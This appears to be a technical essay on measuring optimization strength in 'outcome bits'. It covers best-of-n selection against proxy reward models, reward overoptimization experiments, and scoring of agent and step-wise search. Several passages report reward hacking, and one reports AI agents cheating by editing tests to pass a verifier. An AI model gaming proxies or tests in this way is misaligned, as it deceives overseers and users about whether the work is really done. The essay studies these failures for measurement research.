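| Ranking | Fresh scripts at least as good | Outcome bits |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier: does it pass the unit tests? | 500 | 1 |
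| Reward model's score | 2 | 9.0 |
| A programmer's preference | 125 | 3 |
| The user's real goal: a clean list with no customer missing | 900 | 0.15 |

The script's long, tidy comments earn it a high score from the reward model, and a programmer finds it easier to read than most. But it merges any two customers who share a name. The tests don't check for this, and most of the fresh scripts avoid it.

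These numbers are all correct. The 9 bits are evidence that something selected hard for the reward model's score, and the 0.15 bits mean that an ordinary script would probably have served the user better. The ceiling set by the number of draws applies to each ranking separately. If the script was chosen as the best of 1,000, by whatever standard, it had at most a 1% chance of reaching 16.6 bits under any given one of the four rankings.

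### Selecting by a proxy

Programs usually select by a proxy ranking, such as a reward model's, because nobody can compute the true ranking we care about. To see how much true quality this loses, suppose that every response has a proxy score and a true score. Across the base policy's responses, the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A program draws 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

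The highest of 1,000 such scores averages 3.24. About one response in 1,680 scores that high, so a response with this score has 10.7 bits under the proxy ranking. With a correlation of 0.5, its expected true score is half as high, at 1.62. About one response in 19 is that good, which gives 4.3 bits under the true ranking. (Averaging the bits over many runs, instead of taking the bits at the average scores, gives 10.8 and 4.7.) A program that selected by true score would need only 12 draws to do as well.

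Additional draws help less and less. Going from 1,000 draws to a million adds 10 bits under the proxy ranking but only 2.8 under the true one. Far out on a bell curve, bits grow roughly with the square of the score, so halving a score that far out leaves only about a quarter of the bits.

Still, the true score keeps rising in this example. Gao and colleagues analyse the case where the proxy score $\hat X$ is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normal with mean zero, then

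$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 means that the noise has three times the variance of the true score, so each extra point of proxy score raises the expected true score by a quarter of a point. Gao and colleagues point out that selecting harder would never make the results worse if this noise were the proxy's only flaw, but in their experiments, selecting harder did make them worse.

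### Experiments with flawed rewards

In those experiments, the "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of its 100,000 labelled comparisons to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n or reinforcement learning. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the results well:

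$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from runs with up to 1,000 draws, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

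Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) converts proxy and true scores into percentiles among the base policy's responses. If there are no ties, one minus a percentile is the share $q$. The proxy's error on a response is the difference between the response's two percentiles. A proxy that scores every response wrongly but ranks them all correctly therefore has no error, and best-of-n can safely use it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the simplest case, a proxy that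 is always too high by the same amount.

They prove a limit on the regret of best-of-n, which is the average true percentile it loses compared with always returning the best response:

$$\text{regret}\le\delta\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{proxy}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{true}}}\right)+2\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\left(1+\frac{C_{\text{proxy}}-1}{n}\right)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference between any response's two percentiles, and each $C$ is the average number of draws the base policy needs to produce a top response under that ranking, so $\log_2 C$ is the highest possible score in outcome bits. More draws shrink the second term but not the first. The limit is too loose for most practical purposes because regret never exceeds 1. If the top response under each ranking scores 20 bits, the limit is below 1 only if $\delta$ is no more than about 1/2,000.

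Their experiment is more informative. They used Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, to generate up to 256 responses to each of a set of prompts that invite harmful responses, and used GPT-4o to judge harmlessness. When a weak reward model selected the response, harmlessness declined slightly at large $n$. The plotted scores range from about 0.48 to 0.52, compared with about 0.50 to 0.85 for a strong reward model. Soft best-of-n reduced the decline.

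Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found much larger declines. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of reasoning problems and used a reward model to select one. They also trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so its error can also be used to rank answers from most to least typical.

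| Problems | Peak accuracy, chosen by reward | Accuracy at 512 draws, chosen by reward | Accuracy at 512 draws, chosen by typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% |

Without ties, the best of 512 averages 9.8 bits under the reward model's ranking in every row. On BigBench-Hard, the answers selected this way had an accuracy of 1.7%. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward did better on all three sets, which supports Yu and colleagues' view that the damage comes from the reward model misjudging unusual answers. The network had seen only GSM8K questions in training, so the result doesn't depend on familiarity with the test problems.

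How often does this happen? Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses to each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, using six reward models. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the larger variance. This is the combination that makes best-of-n go wrong at large $n$ in their bell-curve example. They estimate the turning point as

$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

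where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ those of the wrong answers'. A large gap between the means postpones the trouble, and a large gap between the spreads brings it forward.

Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising. With one of the reward models, it went from 32.6% at 32 draws to 37.3% at 8,192. In the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%, partly because of how they picked the cases. Also, the runs of 8,192 draws for each problem all came from the same pool of 10,000 responses, so most of them contained the same top-scoring response, and their accuracy largely reflects whether that response was correct. But the two trends do show that average accuracy over many problems can rise while accuracy on some of them falls sharply.

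The same split appears in training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions against a written marking scheme improved on both the proxy and gold scores until around step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the gold score was below its peak.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, found no increase in cheating with more selection. It tests a method in which a second model picks an agent's next action from several candidates. A judge examined all 2,300 attempts that passed the verifier and found cheating, such as edits to the tests, in only 17. Of these, 9 occurred with four candidates per action and 4 with eight. However, eight candidates is little selection compared with 512, and a check for cheating doesn't catch honest solutions with bugs that the tests miss.

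### Adding outcome bits to a plot against KL

Gao and colleagues plotted proxy and gold scores against distance from the initial policy. We could also plot the average outcome bits under the proxy ranking and under the gold ranking. For best-of-n without ties, the proxy curve follows from the number of draws, so only the gold curve would add information. In the jointly normal example with 1,000 draws, the KL is 8.5 bits and the winner averages 10.8 bits under the proxy and 4.7 under the true ranking.

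Both curves would help diagnose problems in a trained model. If the model had changed mostly in ways unrelated to the reward, it would have a large KL but few bits under either ranking. If it had learned to exploit the proxy's mistakes, it would have many bits under the proxy ranking and few under the gold ranking. The KL could be the same in both cases, but the developer should look for wasted training in the first case and for a better reward model in the second. Raw scores give some of this information too, but not on a scale that is comparable across prompts.

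Outcome bits hardly separate mediocre responses from terrible ones, so they would poorly show how bad the damage gets. Even a collapse to the worst responses the base policy writes would lower the gold curve by at most 1.44 bits from its starting point. The plot should therefore keep the gold score as well.

### Order and magnitude

Outcome bits depend only on the order of the outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it barely beats the worst.

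Ignoring magnitudes matters most when an action's result is uncertain. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action gives 3 for certain. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so it scores $\log_2(3/2)=0.58$ bits. Another action gives an even chance of 0 or 4. The worst outcome scores 0 bits and the best scores $\log_2 3=1.58$, so this action averages 0.79. The second action scores higher, although its expected utility is 2 and the first action's is 3.

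The gamble is worse than doing nothing, since the default has an expected utility of 2.33. Subtracting the default's average score of 0.72 bits doesn't help, because the gamble then scores slightly above zero and the sure 3 slightly below. This happens because averaging the bits amounts to treating them as utilities. The middle outcome is 37% of the way from the worst to the best in bits, compared with 75% in utility.

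MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to fix this by replacing the share of probability with a share of utility. They measure every utility from the worst outcome and ask what fraction of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least this good. In the example, the sure 3 now scores 0 bits and the gamble 0.40, which is no better. The new score also depends on things that can't happen. If we add an outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero, the best outcome's score goes from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. (They write that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but their formula actually moves it back towards the ordinary rank-based score.)

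They then listed seven conditions that a measure based on utilities should meet:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. So does adding a constant to all of them.
4. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
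6. Choosing between two actions at random scores the corresponding average of their scores.
7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

Outcome bits meet the second, third and sixth criteria. They fail the fifth because of the gamble, and the fourth because even the default has a positive average. They fail the first because of ties. Raising the middle outcome's utility from 3 to 3.99 changes no score, but raising it to 4 ties it with the best outcome, whose score drops from 1.58 bits to 0.58.

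A measure meets the first six conditions only if it is expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and multiplied by some positive factor. For example, we could divide the gain in expected utility by the standard deviation of utility under the default. The sure 3 would then score 0.39 and the gamble −0.20. Gao and colleagues do nearly the same when they shift and scale gold scores to have mean zero and variance one under the initial policy.

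The first six conditions can be met together, though people call this an impossibility result. They conflict with the seventh, which is informal. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped for something that is to utility what information is to probability, and a rescaled expected utility seemed too close to what they had started with. They allow that a subtler choice of factor might still give an interesting measure, but regard the result as moderately strong evidence against such a measure. The proof shows only that outcome bits can't also measure expected benefit, not that they are incoherent.

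One could also reject some of the conditions. One reader questioned the fourth and fifth with the example of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery. The job pays more, but the robbery could well take more optimization. If the measure is about how hard a result is to achieve, it shouldn't have to follow expected utility. Garrabrant's proposal keeps the fourth and fifth conditions and gives up the sixth.

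Alex Altair rejects the premise that a measure of optimization should use utilities. In a reply under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering. Agents are a narrower class, and they need utilities because they choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose the states from worst to best are A, B, C, D and E, and an agent starts at C. It can choose either a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering doesn't settle which is better, so the agent also needs to know how much better some states are than others, such as E than D. Natural selection doesn't require such comparisons, because it produces variants and some of them die.

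Other readers doubted that the distinction is so clear. One pointed out that gradient descent, which Altair counts as optimization without agency, can be described as locally minimising a utility. Another suggested that if a ball rolling down a hill ends up in one hole twice as often as in another, the states could be weighted by those frequencies.

Altair's distinction works well for language models up to a point. A best-of-n program compares finished texts, so it needs only an ordering, and outcome bits are a suitable measure of the text it returns. But a developer choosing between two search methods is choosing between gambles, and the method with the higher average of outcome bits may have the lower expected utility, as in the example with three outcomes. When magnitudes matter and someone can supply them, the developer should compare expected utilities and use the bits only to describe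 how rare the results are.

### Rankings chosen after seeing the output

*Measuring Optimization Power* takes the preference ordering as given. If we can choose the ordering after seeing the output, we can get almost any score we like, because every string is the best under some ordering. For example, suppose the base policy writes a particular rambling response with probability $2^{-500}$. That response scores 500 bits under an ordering that puts it first and ties all the other strings.

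It is easy to make a milder version of this mistake by accident. Suppose a developer scores a response under 64 different marking schemes and reports the highest result. An unselected response has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching 10 bits under any one scheme, but its chance of doing so under at least one of the 64 could be as high as 1 in 16.

The simplest protection is to fix the ranking before anyone sees the output. The ranking can then be as complicated as we like. It can be a reward model with billions of parameters or one editor's taste, provided the editor compares the responses without knowing which one is being tested. But a ranking fixed in advance can miss unexpected successes. If a search for a proof of one theorem happens to produce a brilliant proof of another, the ranking may put it at the bottom.

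Alternatively, we can allow any ranking but charge for the length of its description. Let $L(R)$ be the number of bits it takes to write down the ranking $R$ in some fixed language, and let $q_R$ be the share under that ranking. The adjusted score is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q_R(y)}-L(R).$$

If no ranking's description is the beginning of another's, then the sum of $2^{-L(R)}$ over all rankings is at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. An unselected response reaches $k$ adjusted bits under a particular ranking with probability at most $2^{-k-L(R)}$. Summing over all rankings, we find that the chance of it reaching $k$ adjusted bits under any of them is at most $2^{-k}$. A single ranking fixed in advance would give the same guarantee, but this one still holds if we see the response first and then pick the ranking that gives it the most adjusted bits.

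Subtracting the number of bits needed to describe the ranking solves the problem of the rambling response. To describe a ranking that puts one exact string first, we have to write out the string. An efficient code based on the base policy needs about 500 bits for that, so nothing is left after the subtraction. Now suppose that the first letters of a response's 26 sentences run from A to Z. If the base policy produces this pattern once in $2^{80}$ responses and the pattern takes 30 bits to describe, the response keeps 50 bits. That seems right, because something other than ordinary sampling almost certainly produced the response, even if nobody had thought to look for the pattern.

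If we subtract the length of the ranking's description from the score, the result depends on the language the description is written in. Someone could design a language with a one-bit name for the exact string they want to praise, so we have to fix the language in advance instead of the ranking. Human preferences also tend to have very long descriptions. Writing out a reward model with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16 billion bits, far more than any response could score. We can only avoid such a large penalty by giving the model a short name in the language beforehand, which is nearly the same as fixing the ranking.

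A developer can list the candidate rankings in advance and assign each a penalty in bits to subtract from results reported under it. With 64 marking schemes and equal penalties, each penalty is 6 bits, so a reported 10 bits becomes 4. The penalties can also be unequal, so if the main scheme's penalty is 1 bit, up to 32 others can have penalties of 6 bits each.

Even the direction of a ranking can be chosen after seeing the response. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how well a given utility function explains a policy's behaviour. A policy that minimises the utility can score as high on this measure as one that maximises it. If we similarly calculated outcome bits under both a ranking and its reverse and reported the higher score, an unselected response would be up to twice as likely to reach any given score. We should therefore subtract 1 bit from the reported score.

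For a benchmark or a product, where the developer knows what the outputs are for, it makes more sense to fix the ranking in advance and apply no penalty. The penalty is more useful to an auditor who suspects that a model is pursuing some aim but doesn't know which. The auditor can test many possible aims against the model's outputs, and any aim that still scores high after the penalty deserves a closer look.

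## Outputs found by step-by-step search and by agents

A best-of-n program selects once, when the responses are finished, while a tree search selects many times along the way. An agent, which is a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads the results before deciding what to do next, also selects many times. When each choice is scored in bits, the selection count and the KL add up over independent steps, but outcome bits usually don't.

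### Ten steps with four candidates each

Suppose a response has ten steps, and the quality score of each step the base policy writes is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The quality of the response is the sum of the ten scores. A program samples four candidates for each step and keeps the best.

The best of four such scores averages 1.03, so the finished response averages 10.3. The base policy's own totals have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}=3.16$, which puts 10.3 at 3.26 standard deviations above their mean. About one base-policy response in 1,760 is that good, so this total is worth 10.8 outcome bits. The program could instead have spent the same 40 step-samples on four whole responses and kept the best of those. The average total would then be only 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. About one response in 6.6 is that good, which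 gives 2.7 bits. (Averaging the bits over many runs, instead of taking the bits at the average total, gives 11.1 and 3.0.)

| | Best of four at each step | Best of four whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps sampled | 40 | 40 |
| Selection count | 20 | 2 |
| KL | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| Outcome bits at the average total | 10.8 | 2.7 |

The count of 20 bits corresponds to the $4^{10}$, or about a million, ways to combine the candidates. Taking the best candidate at each step finds the best of these combinations. But the combinations all reuse the same 40 candidates, so they vary much less than a million separate responses would. The best of a million separate responses would average 20.8 outcome bits.

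Adding up outcome bits step by step overstates the result even more because a strong step can make up for a weak one, the same problem as with the puzzle solver's three runs. Each step averages 3.01 bits when we rank it against fresh versions of that step, which adds up to 30.1 bits for all ten.

The KL of 9.2 bits happens to be close to the outcome bits here. An exponential tilt could reach the same average total with a KL of 7.6 bits, so 7.6 is the score under Garrabrant's proposal.

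Since the two methods use the same amount of compute, their results can be compared directly in outcome bits. To match the step-by-step result by sampling whole responses, the base policy would have to write about 17,600 steps on average. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* explains why searching over whole plans tends to improve results so slowly. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of components, so if a plan's value grows only in proportion to that number, the gains grow with the logarithm of the amount of search. The program in the example avoids this because it can evaluate each component separately.

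The program also has to score the steps accurately. Suppose it selects steps by a score that correlates at 0.5 with their true quality. The average total halves to 5.1, which is worth 4.3 outcome bits, while the count and the KL stay the same. With a correlation below about 0.32 ($1/\sqrt{10}$), the program would do worse than one that always picks the best of four whole responses.

### Steps that depend on each other

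In most real tasks the steps interact. Suppose a program has two halves, and the base policy writes each half with one of two date formats, chosen at random. The program passes its tests only if the formats match. Half of the base policy's programs pass, so a passing program scores 1 bit. When the halves are scored separately, neither format is better, so each half scores 0 bits. If the step scorer rates one format higher, each half that uses it scores 1 bit, and a program that uses it in both halves gets a total of 2 bits.

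There is a way to divide the outcome bits among the steps so that they always add up. Take the finished response, and let $V_t$ be the probability that the base policy, continuing from the end of step $t$, would finish with a response at least as good. Before the first step, this probability is $q$. After the last, it is 1. Therefore

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2\frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}.$$

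Each step gets credit for how much it improves the base policy's chance of success. Suppose the base policy proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts. A search finds a lemma from which the base policy would succeed one time in 10. The next step lowers that chance to one in 20, but the search still finishes the proof. The lemma gets 6.6 bits, the next step gets −1 and the rest of the proof gets 4.3, which adds up to the 9.97 bits for the whole proof.

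The drawback is that we can't assign credit until the response is finished, because the finished response sets the standard. We also have to restart the base policy from every intermediate point. For an agent, this means restoring its files and everything else it has changed. That is easy in a sandbox, but impossible if the agent has done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

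Another kind of sequence applies each round of optimization to the results of the last. In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call sequences the most interesting direction for future work. One possible condition they mention is that if one process moves the default distribution to a second, and another process moves the second to a third, the two scores should add up to the score for the whole move.

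Two rounds of best-of-4 can test whether a measure adds up across rounds, because the best of four winners is the best of 16 draws. The selection count adds correctly, since 2 + 2 = 4 bits. The KL sum is too low, at 0.92 + 0.92 = 1.84 bits against 2.65 for best-of-16. The sum of average outcome bits is too high, at 3.01 + 3.01 = 6.01 against 4.88, mainly because it counts the 1.44-bit average of an unselected response twice. With that average subtracted from each round and from best-of-16, the two rounds total 3.13 bits and best-of-16 has 3.43.

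### Bits per token

A March 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong raised the question of whether bits add up over single tokens. The original poster wanted to explain how language models could be so capable without behaving like relentless optimizers. The poster proposed that a model resembles a giant lookup table of short computations, and that the token passed from one computation to the next is a bottleneck of about 10 bits. One commenter objected that later computations can also read the model's internal states at earlier tokens, which hold much more than 10 bits.

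The author also raised an objection to the proposal. If each token adds about 10 bits of optimization pressure to the text so far, a long text could accumulate a lot. In reply, the author questioned whether such bits ever add up and, if they sometimes do, whether they do in this case.

The division of credit above gives a partial answer. If the base policy writes a token with probability $p$, then $V_{t-1}$ is at least $pV_t$, so the token's credit is at most $\log_2(1/p)$. A token that the base policy would choose once in 1,024 times can therefore contribute up to 10 bits, and these contributions do add. But it contributes the full 10 only if no other token could have led to an equally good response, and usually many could. Most tokens are also far more probable than that. The average token can contribute only 0.3 to 0.4 bits at the branching factors that Yang and colleagues measured on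 multiple-choice questions.

Tokens that the model samples without any selection add no optimization relative to the base policy. If no outcomes tie, an unselected response averages 1.44 outcome bits, whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000. Counting ten bits per token would make sense only with a different default, such as an untrained model.

### Coding an output by its random seed

Much of what an agent achieves depends on its tools, so it would be useful to know how many bits each tool contributes. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measure this by compression. An encoder starts with an output and sends a decoder a message from which the decoder can reconstruct an acceptable version. The codelength is the length of this message in bits. It excludes the model, the tools and the task description, which the encoder and decoder share. A more capable shared system allows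 a shorter message.

If the decoder has to reproduce a text exactly, arithmetic coding takes fewer than $\log_2(1/p) + 2$ bits, where $p$ is the model's probability of writing the text. When many different outputs are acceptable, seed coding can take far fewer bits. A random seed is a number that fixes all of a sampler's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same output. The encoder tries up to $N$ seeds and sends the index of one that gives an acceptable output, which takes $\log_2 N$ bits, rounded up. If none does, the encoder uses arithmetic coding to send the original text. One more bit indicates which method it used.

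The marginal bit value of a tool or other component is the average number of bits it removes from the message. Qin and Zhang measured it in five small experiments, one of which has two parts:

| Experiment | What the decoder has to recover | Component added | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text | 1 MiB of Wikipedia with every line backwards | Line-reversing tool | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 |
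| Chess | 6,005 moves from 100 online games | List of legal moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 |
| Proteins, exact | 30% of the positions in 100 proteins | A related protein as a template | 200.65 per protein | 116.80 |
| Proteins, by function | Any protein that passes tests for the right family | Feedback on failed attempts | 402.99 per protein | 27.58 |
| Question answering | Answers to 100 HotpotQA questions | Relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 |
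| Stories | A version of each of 64 short stories with the same plot | 64 candidate summaries instead of 1 | 292.1 per story | 127.5 |

All the models were small. The story system sends a summary and a seed, and the decoder recreates the story from the summary. Trying more summaries lets the encoder pick a shorter one that still works. Most of the gain comes early. The system used 175.3 bits per story with 8 summaries and 127.5 with 64. Qin and Zhang found that messages got longer as they made the standard for an acceptable story stricter, but their design guarantees this because each stricter standard accepts a subset of the same candidates.

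Codelength and outcome bits are closest in the question-answering experiment. If only one wording counts as correct, the codelength $\log_2(1/p)$ equals the outcome bits of the correct answer. The correct answer averages 24.46 bits when the default has no documents and 6.17 bits when it includes the relevant ones. This 18.3-bit drop is the same kind we get by switching the default from an older model to a better-trained one. Irrelevant documents reduced the codelength by only 2.95 bits on average, and increased it for 24 of the 100 questions.

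In the chess experiment, the two measures are largely unrelated. The list of legal moves saves 3.3 bits per move, as if the model had put about a tenth of its probability on legal moves. But the task is to recover the players' actual moves, including blunders. A blunder to which the model assigns low probability has a long code, although it would get few outcome bits under any sensible ranking of moves.

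Seed coding comes closer to outcome bits in principle. If the decoder may return anything at least as good as the original, the encoder can send the number of the first seed that works. When the chance $q$ that a seed works is small, the most efficient code for this number averages $\log_2(1/q)+1.44$ bits. Qin and Zhang instead use fixed-length indexes, so a success takes the same number of bits whether one seed in two works or one in thirty.

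This matters for the largest saving in the table, the 375 bits from feedback on proteins. The system without feedback mutates known proteins at random and makes up to 32 attempts. The system with feedback starts from the same attempts, but when one fails because it lacks certain short patterns, the system gets a list of the missing patterns and up to two rounds of repair. Feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98%. A success takes 6 bits with either system, so the average of 402.99 bits without feedback implies that each failure takes about 1,250. Avoiding 30 failures per 100 proteins therefore saves about 375 bits per protein, practically the whole effect. If the fallback took twice as many bits, the saving from feedback would appear almost twice as large.

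The result is very different in outcome bits. If all the proteins were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 68% chance of success within 32 attempts would mean that 3.5% of single attempts succeed, so an accepted protein would be worth 4.8 bits. With feedback, 11.5% of single attempts would succeed, so an accepted protein would be worth 3.1 bits. Feedback would reduce the value by 1.7 bits because it would make success about three times as common.

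Computing power also affects the two measures differently. Qin and Zhang point out that if any output that passes a public test is acceptable and the decoder has unlimited time, the encoder need not send anything, because the decoder can try seeds until one passes. The codelength is then zero, but a proof that the base policy finds once in a million attempts still counts as 20 outcome bits.

Codelength has a practical advantage because it can show that a tool raised the chance of success from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-10}$, an improvement of 90 bits, when sampling would find no success with or without the tool. But as Qin and Zhang note, a component's value depends on what the system already has. If two search tools find the same document, whichever we add first gets nearly all the credit.

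Observing a few bits of information can also let a system perform many more bits of optimization. One researcher conjectured that observing $k$ bits of the environment lets a system perform at most $k$ more bits of optimization, then gave a counterexample. In it, a channel accepts a million-bit message only if it comes with a random 50-bit password. A sender without the password can control about a billionth of a bit of the outcome on average, while a sender who has it controls about a million bits. An agent that finds a password in a file may have gained nearly all its influence in that one step.

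### Inferring search from a score

*Measuring Optimization Power* describes highly optimized events as strong evidence of an optimizing process. A commenter objected that this repeats a common mistake about p-values. The score uses the probability of doing at least this well without optimization. Evidence depends instead on a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the actual result with and without optimization. If we knew that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though a result at least that good had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by luck.

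Best-of-n makes a response with share $q$ about $n(1-q)^{n-1}$ times as likely as a single draw does. For a 10-bit response and 1,000 draws, that is a factor of 377, which is strong evidence for best-of-1,000 over a single draw. With a million draws, the factor is less than $10^{-400}$, because at least one of the draws would almost certainly be better than a 10-bit response.

The score does limit the evidence. Suppose a process favours good responses, meaning it never multiplies a worse response's probability by more than a better one's. If it makes our response $r$ times as likely, it makes every better response at least $r$ times as likely. The responses at least as good as ours then have total probability at least $rq$. This can't exceed 1, so $r$ is at most $1/q$, and a 10-bit result gives at most 10 bits of evidence for any such process.

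The chance that a response came from search also depends on how common search is. If one response in 10,000 on some service comes from best-of-1,000 sampling and the others are single draws, a 10-bit response has only about a 4% chance of having come from search.

Even when luck is ruled out, we can't tell from a high score where the effort took place. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once but which searches in every game. An agent that runs a script someone else wrote is a similar case. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot would then have far more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Another commenter asked about the principle of least action in physics, by which moving bodies follow paths that beat any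 the commenter could think of, so planets score very well by that ranking without searching.

An agent can also score highly by looking up a good answer that someone stored in a tool or document. An answer that the model has memorised is less of a problem, because the base policy writes it often and it therefore scores low. In an easy environment, the result may have been likely anyway. For example, a shop's sales will probably rise in December whatever its agent does, so if we estimate the default from sales in other months, the agent gets credit for the seasonal rise. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), by Altair, introduces "counterfactual optimization" for systems that tend to move up or down the ranking by default.

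Several tests can help to tell these explanations apart:

| Source of the high score | Repeat the task | Change the task | Allow less search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Stored answer | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Easy environment, wrong default | Stays high | Falls if the new environment is harder | Stays high |
| Search while running | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
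| Skill from training, older model as default | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high |

Repetition quickly helps show whether a result was due to luck, since a second unselected response has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching 10 bits again by luck. The best way to test whether the environment was easy is to run it with the agent switched off.

The main test for stored answers is to change the task enough that the old answer no longer works, for example by using new numbers in a problem or a different bug in the code. We should also look at the individual scores, because the average can hide stored answers. A system that has stored 20-bit answers to a tenth of the tasks and is ordinary on the rest averages 3.3 bits, about the same as a system that picks the best of five responses every time.

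Varied tasks also guard against choosing a ranking to fit the result. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky argues that we use some of the evidence to infer what a system prefers and how capable it is, so assuming a goal is justified only if the improvement in our predictions outweighs the evidence used. He adds in a comment that with a single task, describing the goal may take about as long as describing the output. With a hundred tasks, the same goal can predict all hundred outcomes.

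He also suggests preferring this kind of explanation to a mechanical one when we can disturb a system so much that we can't predict its next steps, but can still predict where it will end up. To test an agent this way, we can remove a file it was using or block a website, and see whether it reaches the same result by another route, which a script with one stored solution would fail to do.

A critic of Yudkowsky's measure, in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, preferred Shane Legg's AIQ, a test that averages an agent's performance over many randomly generated environments. We can also average outcome bits over random tasks, so the two approaches are compatible.

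None of this separates search from skill that a model acquired in training, since both carry over to new tasks. To separate them, we have to restrict the search. If a program that normally picks the best of 1,000 responses can draw only 10, its average falls from 10.8 bits to 4.2. When a model searches within its written reasoning, we can limit the length of that reasoning instead. However, a drop could then also mean that the model ran out of room for an ordinary calculation.

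## Estimating very small shares in practice

To estimate $q$ for the winner of a best-of-n search, we need fresh draws, because the winner always ranks first among its own n draws, whatever $q$ is. If we make as many fresh draws as the search did, the best response overall is equally likely to come from the search or the fresh draws, so half the time no fresh response is as good as the winner. Even with nine times as many fresh draws as the search made, there is a 10% chance that none is as good. Estimating $q$ by plain sampling therefore usually takes more draws than the search did.

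Reusing the old sample does less harm if the ranking we care about isn't the one used to pick the winner. Suppose a program selects the best of 1,000 responses by a reward model, and we want the winner's share under a programmer's ranking. The 999 losers are ordinary draws, except that none scored above the winner on the reward model. That excludes only about the top 1/1,000 of the base policy's responses, so the estimated share is off by about 1/1,000 at most. An error of that size hardly matters if the true share is 1 in 20, but it could ruin the estimate if it is 1 in 2,000.

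### How far plain sampling reaches

If $N$ fresh draws include $k$ that are at least as good as the response we are scoring, the estimate of $q$ is $k/N$. For small $q$, the relative error of this estimate is about $1/\sqrt{Nq}$, so it depends only on $Nq$, the expected number of such draws. A factor-of-two error in $q$ changes the score by one bit, whether the true score is 5 bits or 25. The table shows how far the true score could plausibly be from the estimate.

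| Fresh responses at least as good | 95% interval for the true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 bits below the estimate to 5.3 above |
| 5 | 1.2 below to 1.6 above |
| 10 | 0.9 below to 1.1 above |
| 100 | 0.3 below to 0.3 above |

The program that scored 8.6 bits did so because 5 of 2,000 fresh programs did as well, but with so few successes, its true score could be anywhere from 7.4 to 10.3 bits. Ten successes are enough for most purposes, but getting them takes about 10 million draws for a 20-bit result and 10 billion for a 30-bit one.

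If no fresh response does as well, the estimated share is zero and the score is infinite, so it is more sensible to report a lower limit on the score. If the true share is $q$, the chance of no success in $N$ draws is $(1-q)^N$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/N$. No success in 10,000 draws shows, at 95% confidence, only that the score exceeds about 11.7 bits. Ten times as many draws, still with no success, would raise that limit by 3.3 bits.

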